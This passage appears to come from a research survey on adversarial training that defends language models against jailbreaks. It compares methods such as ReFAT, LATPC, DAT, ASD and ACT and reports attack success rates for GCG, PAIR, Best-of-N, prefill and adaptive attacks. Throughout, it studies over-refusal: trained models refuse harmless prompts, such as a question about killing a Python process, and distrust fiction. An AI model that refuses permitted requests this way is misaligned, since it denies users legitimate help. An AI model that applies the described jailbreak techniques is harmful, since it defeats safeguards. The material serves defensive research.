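A strong enough attack can make a harmful request look harmless inside the model. ReFAT is the clearest case, because its refusal direction r is exactly the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations. Subtracting r from every harmful prompt at one layer gives

$$\operatorname{mean}\big(h(\text{harmful})\big)-r=\operatorname{mean}\big(h(\text{harmless})\big)$$

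The attack moves the centre of the harmful prompts exactly onto the centre of the harmless ones, and the model then has to learn to refuse there.

Suppose a model decided whether to refuse from a single number, which is 1 for a typical harmful request, 0 for a typical harmless one, and 0.3 for the question about killing a Python process. If the attack lowers harmful requests by 0.6, to 0.4, the model can refuse everything above 0.35 and still answer the Python question. If the attack lowers them by 1, to 0, the model can refuse them only by refusing everything. A real model can also use thousands of other numbers, such as ones that represent the topic. But if it learns to refuse because of the topic, it may also refuse harmless questions about that topic.

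The same thing can happen in text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". The added words arguably make the request harmless, so the paper warns against requiring models to resist every possible suffix.

Some direct evidence of the overlap comes from *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (LATPC), which plots Llama 3 8B's activations before and after adversarial training. Harmless prompts that look harmful were grouped with ordinary harmless prompts before training, but lay between the harmless and harmful groups afterwards. Over-refusal also rose. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that this movement caused the refusals. A stronger attack might move these prompts further, but the plots don't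 compare different strengths.

The wording of the training data can also cause over-refusal, even without an attack. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to harmless phrases inside harmful training requests, which the model learns to associate with refusing. The results of Akhondzadeh and colleagues fit this explanation. After their training, Qwen2.5 14B refused 68% of harmless prompts that use a word with two meanings, up from 8%, and 64% of those with figurative language, up from 4%. Most of these refusals were indirect. For example, the model once called ending a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands anyway.

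The LATPC experiments allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. On Mistral 7B, refusal training without an attack raised over-refusal on 130 OR-Bench prompts from 22.5% to 49.2%, while ReFAT raised it to 45.7%. On Gemma 7B, the rate rose from 13.1% to 23.1% without an attack and to 23.8% with ReFAT. The results differed clearly only on Llama 3 8B, where the rate rose from 10.0% to 18.6% without an attack and to 29.2% with ReFAT. The methods may differ in more than the attack, but on Mistral and Gemma, refusal training alone seems to account for nearly all of the increase.

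### Does a stronger attack make it worse?

A direct test would change only the radius, the number of attack steps or how often the attack is used, and report compliance with harmless requests alongside ASR. The main studies of these settings don't do this. Xhonneux and colleagues scored their radius sweep and one-step experiment on general knowledge tests. The LATPC sweep of attack strength reports only ASR and fluency. Yu and colleagues chose how often to use ReFAT's attack based on refusals of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues tested on XSTest, but they varied the number of steps together with the weight of a penalty that protects harmless answers. WARDEN's drop in compliance with harmless requests comes from example weights, not attack strength.

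In one uncontrolled comparison, the model trained with a larger attack radius answered fewer harmless requests, as expected. CAT, with a radius of at least 0.1, lowered the share of the 40 harmless requests that Phi-3-Mini answered from 97.5% to 65%, while CAPO, with a radius of 0.05, lowered it only to 90%. The two methods also use different losses, so the radius may not explain the difference. And Gemma answered all 40 requests after CAT, even though its CAT radius was at least as large as its CAPO radius.

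Akhondzadeh and colleagues give the most detailed record of how over-refusal develops during training. In their method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), the model answers a request modified by an attack, while a frozen copy of the model is given the original request, which it normally refuses. Whenever the model's answer is harmful, training moves its prediction of each token toward the copy's. Each round starts with a new search for attacks on the current model. The table gives percentages, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks works.

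| Round | Qwen2.5 14B, ASR | Qwen2.5 14B, XSTest | Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, ASR | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | Llama 3 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 90 | 70.0 | 78.7 | 93 | 73.2 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 22 | 25.6 | 78.3 | 34 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 31.2 | 78.2 | 23 | 56.8 | 63.3 |
| 7 | – | – | – | 8 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

The share of harmless prompts that Qwen answered fell from 84% to 31%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. Judged by MMLU alone, the training would seem to have done little damage. Over-refusal mostly grew as ASR fell, though Qwen improved on both measures between rounds 3 and 5. The attack search budget was about the same in every round, so these results are evidence about the effect of more training, not stronger attacks.

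### Harmless data

CAT and R2D2 both train on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request, yet Zephyr answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests after CAT and fewer than half after R2D2. So factors other than the amount of harmless data also matter. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* builds harmless training requests around the same phrases that appear in the harmful ones. On Llama 2, this kept refusals of harmless requests much lower than a general instruction dataset did, with far fewer examples.

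Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical scenarios. To choose training prompts, they had the model answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times and kept those that worked on some tries but not all. They trained on either the half that worked most often or a random half, using one of the model's own safe answers as the target. In two further versions, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless ones worded like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer.

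The table shows ASR and refusals of two kinds of harmless prompt, all in per cent.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, ASR | Llama 3 8B, jailbreak-like | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3.2 3B, ASR | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak-like | Llama 3.2 3B, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
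| Random half, plus harmless prompts | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |
| Hardest half, plus harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |

When trained without harmless prompts, both models refused most harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts to the training greatly reduced these refusals but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. The comparison is well controlled because each pair of runs used the same jailbreak prompts in the same order. Still, every trained model refused more harmless prompts than the original model did.

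These prompts resemble a discrete attack using harmless requests, since their wording pushes the model to refuse when it should comply. AdvGame includes such attacks in its training loop by rewarding the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request. A continuous version would shift the embeddings of a harmless request until the model refused it, then train the model to answer anyway. CAT and LAT attack only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether this would work.

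Training against attacks on both harmful and harmless requests could also create contradictory requirements. If a harmful request and a harmless one are 1.0 apart in the model's activations, and attacks can shift each by up to 0.6, some points are within reach of both, and the model would have to both refuse and comply there.

### Staying close to the original model

Another countermeasure penalises the model for changing its answers to harmless requests. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, computed for each token:

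$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Here p₀(v) and p_θ(v) are the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give to token v. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.37 if training makes the two equally likely, and 1.76 if training reverses their probabilities. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's original answers, whereas ordinary training on harmless conversations teaches it to copy answers from someone else.

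ASD uses the same idea with the two models swapped in the formula. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested it by training Llama 3 8B for one round with and without the penalty. The model answered 75.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with the penalty and none without it. But attacks succeeded 98% of the time with the penalty and 1% without it, so this experiment doesn't show a better trade-off at equal robustness.

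The longer Llama run is more encouraging. After seven rounds with the penalty, the model had an attack success rate of 8% and still answered 44% of the harmless prompts. That run also used a lower learning rate, and half the prompts in its penalty were harmless ones that look harmful. These two differences may have helped as much as the penalty itself.

A KL penalty limits changes in a model's answers only for requests similar to those it is computed on. Ordinary conversations rarely mention killing anything, so a model can keep its answers to them almost unchanged and still refuse the Python question. ASD also uses the model from the start of the current round as the reference, so small changes can add up over several rounds without the penalty ever becoming large.

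### How LATPC works

LATPC has one part that works during training and another that works when people use the model. It builds on ReFAT, but attacks only some of the numbers in an activation, which its developers call safety-critical dimensions. Training works like this:

1. At each step, draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Pair them up and subtract each harmless activation from its harmful partner at the last token.
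2. For each dimension k, calculate the average difference and its variance across the pairs.
3. Keep the 30% of dimensions with the lowest variance, where the difference is most consistent. Set a mask M to 1 for these and 0 for the rest.
4. Shift the activation h of each harmful training request to

$$\hat h=h-\lambda\,M\odot \bar D,\qquad \lambda=0.6$$

where D̄ is the vector of average differences and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number.

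5. Train the model to refuse with this shift in place, and train on harmless conversations as usual.

If the average differences were the same size in every dimension, this attack would be about a third as long as the full difference, since 0.6 × √0.3 ≈ 0.33. The mask changes during training but is the same for every request.

Low variance is a questionable sign of importance. Suppose that across three pairs, one dimension differs by about 0.01 each time and another differs by 2, 3 and 4. The first has almost no variance and would be chosen, but the second is far better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Dividing the average difference by its spread would avoid this problem. The paper also says in one place that the method picks the dimensions with the highest variability, which contradicts its formula.

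The second part corrects over-refusal while the model is running. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmless but looks harmful:

$$P=\operatorname{sigmoid}(w\cdot h+b)$$

If P is above a small threshold P₀, the method moves the activation along w by

$$\frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0)-w\cdot h-b}{\|w\|}$$

which is just far enough to bring P down to P₀. For example, if w·h + b = 1, the classifier gives a probability of 73%. With a threshold of 1% and ‖w‖ = 2, the activation moves by (−4.6 − 1)/2 = −2.8.

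The next table compares the results in per cent. Over-refusal is the share of 130 OR-Bench prompts that a model refused, and ASR is the attack success rate of a jailbreak template refined by random search.

| Model and measure | Original | ReFAT | LATPC without correction | LATPC with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, over-refusal | 10.0 | 29.2 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASR | 91.8 | 88.1 | 67.9 | 13.8 |
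| Mistral 7B, over-refusal | 22.5 | 45.7 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ASR | 94.3 | 96.9 | 10.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 7B, over-refusal | 13.1 | 23.8 | 48.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 7B, ASR | 24.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Attacking fewer dimensions did not reduce over-refusal. Before the correction, LATPC's rates were nearly twice ReFAT's on all three models, even though its attack was probably smaller. The correction lowered these rates by 15 to 38 percentage points, to about ReFAT's level on Mistral and somewhat above it on Gemma. For Llama, the paper's main results give 26.2% instead of 36.2%. LATPC refuses fewer harmless prompts than ReFAT if the lower figure is right, but more if the higher one is. Nobody has reported how the correction would affect ReFAT's rates.

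The paper says that the correction applies only to harmless prompts the model mistakes for harmful ones. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier never trains on harmful requests and could easily react to them too. Moving a harmful request toward the harmless side should make an attack easier, and on Mistral the attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama it fell by 54 points, which is hard to explain. The test may also favour the correction, because the classifier's training prompts and the 130 test prompts both come from OR-Bench, and the paper doesn't say whether they overlap.

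### Would per-example strength help?

In theory, stronger training should make models refuse harmless requests. Suppose one harmful request is 0.5 away from the nearest harmless prompt in the model's activations and another is 2.0 away. Using an attack radius of 1.0 for both would teach the model to refuse the first request's harmless neighbour, and the attack on the second would be weaker than it could safely be. Radii of 0.4 and 1.6 would avoid both problems.

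But a rule that adjusts the radius to the model's answers, as some rules for image classifiers do, could lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Once the model starts refusing the harmless neighbour, attacks on the first request fail more often. A rule that raises the radius after each failure would then strengthen the attack, and a model that refused everything would get the strongest attacks. To prevent this, the rule would also have to check whether the model still answers nearby harmless prompts, and lower the radius when it doesn't.

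No language-model experiment seems to have tested whether setting attack strength for each example reduces over-refusal. The nearest evidence is Gupta and colleagues' comparison of training on the hardest half of the prompts with training on a random half, which varies the choice of prompts rather than attack strength. When the training data included harmless prompts, the hardest half lowered ASR by about 3 points more than the random half on both models, but it also raised refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts by 19 points more on the 8B model and 14 points more on the 3B model. Using weaker attacks for the requests that fool the model most often might therefore reduce over-refusal, but the model also most needs protection against those requests.

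Both halves may also lie on the same trade-off curve, and adding more harmless prompts to the hardest half might give the same result as the random half. A test of per-example strength would have the same problem, so researchers would need to train with several amounts of harmless data under both fixed and per-example strength, then compare over-refusal at the same attack success rate.

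## Do the trained models resist jailbreaks they have not seen?

Adversarial training often gives some protection against unseen jailbreaks, but how much depends on what is new about them. A jailbreak can contain a new harmful request, come from a stronger version of the training attack, or use a different method.

Most studies test models on new requests. Hu and colleagues, for example, train on requests from HarmBench and test on 100 others from JailbreakBench. If a model fails on new topics, the natural remedy is to train on a wider range of requests, since a stronger attack would still start from the old ones. Strengthening the training attack is most likely to help against a stronger version of the same attack, such as GCG with more steps.

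Added strength helps against a different kind of attack only if the training attack can produce similar changes. Running GCG for more steps still produces suffixes, and the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained on suffixes stayed vulnerable to adversarial tokens at the start of a text. A continuous attack has a similar limit because it shifts the embeddings of the tokens already in the prompt. It cannot turn a 10-token request into a 40-token question about the past, however large the radius. The shift may still have an effect similar to the rewording's deeper inside the model, which is presumably why training on continuous attacks helps against reworded requests at all.

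### Coverage and search

Hu and colleagues designed distributional adversarial training (DAT) for simple rewrites such as a change of tense. They start from the difference between the risk a developer wants to lower and the risk that training lowers:

$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_\delta L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

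Here q is the distribution of all prompts that lead to harmful answers in natural language, and the xᵢ are the n prompts in the training set. A model can fail because the training prompts cover q poorly or because the attack searches poorly around each prompt. More attack steps improve the search, but they don't add past-tense prompts to a dataset that has none.

DAT tries to fix both problems:

1. Take the harmful answers that go with HarmBench's 100 training requests.
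2. For each answer, have a diffusion language model called LLaDA write 1,000 prompts that could have led to it. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can work backwards from an answer to a prompt.
3. Try the prompts on the model that will be trained, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers.
4. Train on these 1,600 prompts with CAT's embedding attack, plus a KL penalty on ordinary conversations.

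Hu and colleagues left the radius unlimited so they would have one fewer setting to tune. They used 20 attack steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B, with a step size of 0.1. If every step moves each number by the full 0.1, the attack can shift it by at most 2 on Llama and 4 on Qwen. Every prompt gets the same number of steps, so DAT has a fixed strength.

The theoretical case for DAT is a bound on how far the risk on LLaDA's prompts, R_diff, can be from the true one:

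$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

The bound requires the loss to lie between −M and M, but DAT's away loss has no lower limit, so no such M exists unless someone clips the loss. η is the average total variation distance between LLaDA's prompts and natural ones, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Two risks between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M anyway, so the bound is useful only if η is well below 1, and the paper doesn't estimate η. DAT also trains on the 16 most effective prompts rather than a random sample, so R_diff isn't quite the risk it lowers. The evidence for DAT therefore has to come from experiments.

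### What DAT improves

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in per cent. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled letters and random capitals. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. The "any attack" column gives the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. The attacks counted there include 1,000 attempts with the unmodified request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest prompts answered |
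|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT is the most useful control because Hu and colleagues retrained it with the same radius and number of steps as DAT, and both models answered 46.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. DAT's lower rate under any attack is therefore not due to a stronger training attack or to refusing more harmless requests. The match isn't perfect, because DAT has a lower learning rate and a heavier penalty in the published settings, although the text describes the optimiser settings as aligned.

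The row without an embedding attack lets us separate the effect of the training prompts from the effect of the attack. Training on diffusion prompts alone cut the success rate of Inpainting from 98% to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%. Adding a 20-step embedding attack cut Best-of-N to zero and GCG from 20% to 8%, but didn't reduce Inpainting further. So the attack helped a great deal against small changes to the text, even of a kind not used in training, but apparently not at all against new phrasings. This is the best available evidence on which unseen jailbreaks attack strength can help with, though it compares the 20-step attack only with no attack, not with weaker or stronger ones.

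DAT's advantage over CAT comes almost entirely from Inpainting. Based on their individual success rates, the other attacks together broke between 13% and 17% of requests for CAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT, so the two models may be equally robust to them. Self-RedTeam's gains also came mostly from a single test. Inpainting is hardly an unseen attack for DAT, since the same kind of generator wrote DAT's training prompts. The result shows only that DAT handles new requests in a style it has trained on. There is no separate result for translations or the past tense, the two failures that motivated the method.

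On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack worked on 93% of requests after training with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. This comparison is less controlled because DAT used 40 attack steps and CAT used only 20. DAT also answered fewer harmless prompts than CAT (46.4% against 54.4%).

Akhondzadeh and colleagues later retested the released DAT models with a more effective version of PAIR. Its success rate rose from 8% in the original tests to 38% on Llama, and from 0% to 35% on Qwen. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose to 47% on Llama and 44% on Qwen. DAT still did far better than LAT, which failed on 96% of requests in the same tests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe their other results as very close to the original ones, but Inpainting's success rate on Llama was 15% instead of 32%. When two tests of the same model differ that much, it is hard to rank defences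 that are only 10 or 20 points apart.

ASD, the paper's own method, had much lower any-attack rates than DAT on both models. However, ASD trains on GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and Inpainting, so these tests mainly measure resistance to new requests.

### Robustness at equal compliance

To compare methods at the same level of compliance, Hu and colleagues trained a series of Llama models with different numbers of attack steps and different weights on the KL penalty. They plotted each model's robustness to Inpainting against its compliance, measured as the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered. DAT models were more robust than CAT and MixAT models at every level of compliance they compared. DAT models that answered nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model were about as robust as CAT and MixAT models that answered far fewer.

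The curve is better evidence than the table because it makes it unlikely that DAT's result came from a lucky choice of setting. But it measures robustness only against Inpainting, where DAT has a built-in advantage. The number of steps and the penalty also changed together, so the curve doesn't show how many steps are best.

### Choosing hard prompts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether DAT needs effective prompts or just more of them. They trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each request and another on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted Inpainting on 78% of test requests, compared with 39% for the other. Training on a single highly effective prompt per request gave 46%, which is still higher than training on the 16 least effective.

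This supports choosing hard examples, but it isn't evidence for per-example strength, because both models trained with the same attack settings on every prompt and differed only in their starting prompts. The researchers also chose the prompts once, by how well they worked on the undefended model, so the selection didn't change as the model learned. A per-example rule would still have to set the attack strength for the chosen prompts, and the image rules differ on how to do this. Friendly adversarial training would stop the attack early on a prompt that already fools the model, while a rule that raised the radius after each failed attack would strengthen the attacks on the other prompts.

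The comparison also covers only two extremes, the hardest and easiest prompts. The worst 16 of LLaDA's 1,000 prompts may be garbled or barely related to the harmful answer, and refusing such prompts would teach the model little about real jailbreaks. Training on 16 random prompts per request would show whether the hardest prompts are especially valuable or the easiest are just useless.

A high success rate seems to be a much poorer guide when choosing between kinds of attack. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten kinds by how often they broke Llama 3 8B and by how much they helped to defend it. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215. Optimised suffixes had the highest success rate, 62%, but came seventh for usefulness. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but came second for usefulness.

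This experiment is limited evidence about adversarial training because its defence put examples of attacks and safe answers in the model's prompt and involved no training. It also covered only ten kinds of attack, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The differences in usefulness were also modest, with role-play scoring 0.890 out of 1 and optimised suffixes 0.846.

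The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When one generator writes many prompts for the same request, a prompt's success may mostly indicate that it is coherent and on topic. When comparing different kinds of attack, the success of one is little evidence of whether others exploit the same weakness.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the best individual attacks don't always make the best combination. On Ministral 3 8B, again without training, the best pair scored 0.854 on a measure that combines robustness with answering harmless prompts. The two attacks with the highest success rates scored 0.572, slightly below the average random pair. With four attacks, however, choosing by success rate scored 0.861, compared with 0.534 for choosing at random. The best combinations' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same score to choose them.

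One experiment did use adversarial training, on Qwen2.5 7B, to test whether a small model could predict how useful a new mix of attacks would be. After the small model learned from 150 measured mixes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real scores. A developer would have to train and test a defended model for each of those mixes, which is a lot of work just to choose training data.

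### Resistance to different kinds of attack

Markasserithodi and colleagues compared two sources of training jailbreaks for CHASE and tested whether the gains carried over to other kinds of attack. The defender trained on PAIR's jailbreaks improved sharply against PAIR but much less against the other attacks. The defender trained on rewrites from CHASE's own attacker improved more evenly. On JailbreakBench, for example, its harmfulness score fell by 75% under AutoDAN, a genetic search over prompts, and by 54% under an attack based on persuasion, but by only 20% under PAIR.

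Translation was the exception. On requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, the trained model's score on JailbreakBench rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and its refusal rate dropped from 92% to 77%. The harm was still small, but training on English rewrites had made the model slightly worse at refusing in other languages.

The CHASE defender's over-refusals may explain why the other attacks did so badly. The defender answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 16% of those about fictional characters and 8% of those set in harmless contexts such as games. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a story or a role, and CHASE's attacker learned to do the same. The defender may therefore resist several unseen attacks because it has learned to distrust fiction in general. That distrust would protect against such attacks, but it would also lead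 the defender to refuse harmless requests from users who write fiction.

Some defences seem to need no jailbreaks in training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. A model trained this way only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training data also included handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Both rejection rates leave little room for improvement, so a harder test might still show a difference between the two versions.

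Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested DAT and ASD with prefill attacks, in which they forced the first eight tokens of a harmful answer. DAT's version of Qwen no longer refused outright, whereas ASD's often did. DAT's model had learned to give almost always the same refusal, with one text making up 99.7% of its 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests. When the forced opening ruled out that text, the model mostly produced loops or stopped early, which is useless but not dangerous. More attack steps during training would probably not have changed this, since the problem lies in the answers the model learned to give rather than the prompts it saw. On Llama, the two methods gave harmful answers equally often, 9% of the time.

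### Fixed tests and trained attackers

A defence judged only on a fixed set of attacks usually looks stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports breaking 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the 12 defences relied on training against attacks. For one of these, a defence against prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under the adapted attack. CAT, LAT and DAT were not among the 12, so the result doesn't show how well models trained with a fresh attack at every step would resist adapted attacks. It is still a reason for caution about DAT's largest gain, which was measured on Inpainting prompts fixed in advance.

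Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested the same models both ways. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It uses pairs of prompts, each with a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The wording differs, but both prompts end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, that mark the start of the model's turn. ACT trains the model to have the same activations there for both versions:

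$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x')_{\ell,t}-h_0(x)_{\ell,t}\big\|^2$$

Here x is the plain request, x′ is the jailbreak, and the sum runs over every layer ℓ and every shared token t. The original model's activations h₀ stay fixed. The original model usually refuses the plain request, so the trained model should refuse the jailbreak too.

The control, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses the same pairs but trains the model to copy the original model's written reasoning and answer. Each model was trained on 100 ordinary instructions and about 100 pairs, whose jailbreaks came from PAIR or a similar method. The jailbreaks didn't change during training, so the attack strength was fixed and the same for both methods.

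The next table gives the ASR, in per cent, of fixed jailbreaks and of an attacking model trained separately against each defended model. The attacking model gets up to 40 attempts at each request.

| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, trained | BCT, fixed | BCT, trained | ACT, fixed | ACT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 94 | 0.0 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 100 | 18.4 | 30 | 0.0 | 0 |
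| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 | 100 | 51.0 | 36 | 2.4 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 | 88 | 14.3 | 57 | 11.2 | 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 97 | 0.0 | 15 | 1.0 | 0 |

On Gemma and Phi-4, the two methods looked about equally robust against the fixed jailbreaks, and ACT's advantage appeared only under the trained attacker. The undefended GPT-OSS-20B looked fairly safe against the fixed jailbreaks but failed on 94% of requests under the trained attacker.

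ACT's results are surprisingly good for a method that trains on 100 fixed jailbreaks, and they seem to contradict *The Attacker Moves Second*, where such training did poorly. The reason may be that matching activations works better than matching answers. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that agreed to the harmful request, ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models complied.

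But the attackers may also have been too weak. Each trained on only 15 requests, and an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little reward to learn from. On Qwen3 1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker did worse than the fixed jailbreaks despite its 40 attempts, so it wasn't finding every weakness. Shah and colleagues caution that attackers with access to the model's gradients might get past either defence.

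ACT also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, compared with 0 to 2 for BCT. MMLU would not detect most over-refusal.

ACT held up much less well against prompt injection, where Shah and colleagues trained it on two simple kinds of injection. On Qwen3 8B, fixed injections from one benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time with ACT and 2.5% with BCT. A trained attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59% of examples with ACT and 94% with BCT. Part of this rise comes from the extra attempts. If the attempts were independent, these rates would correspond to about 10% and 30% per attempt. Each attempt would still be more than ten times as likely to succeed as a fixed injection.
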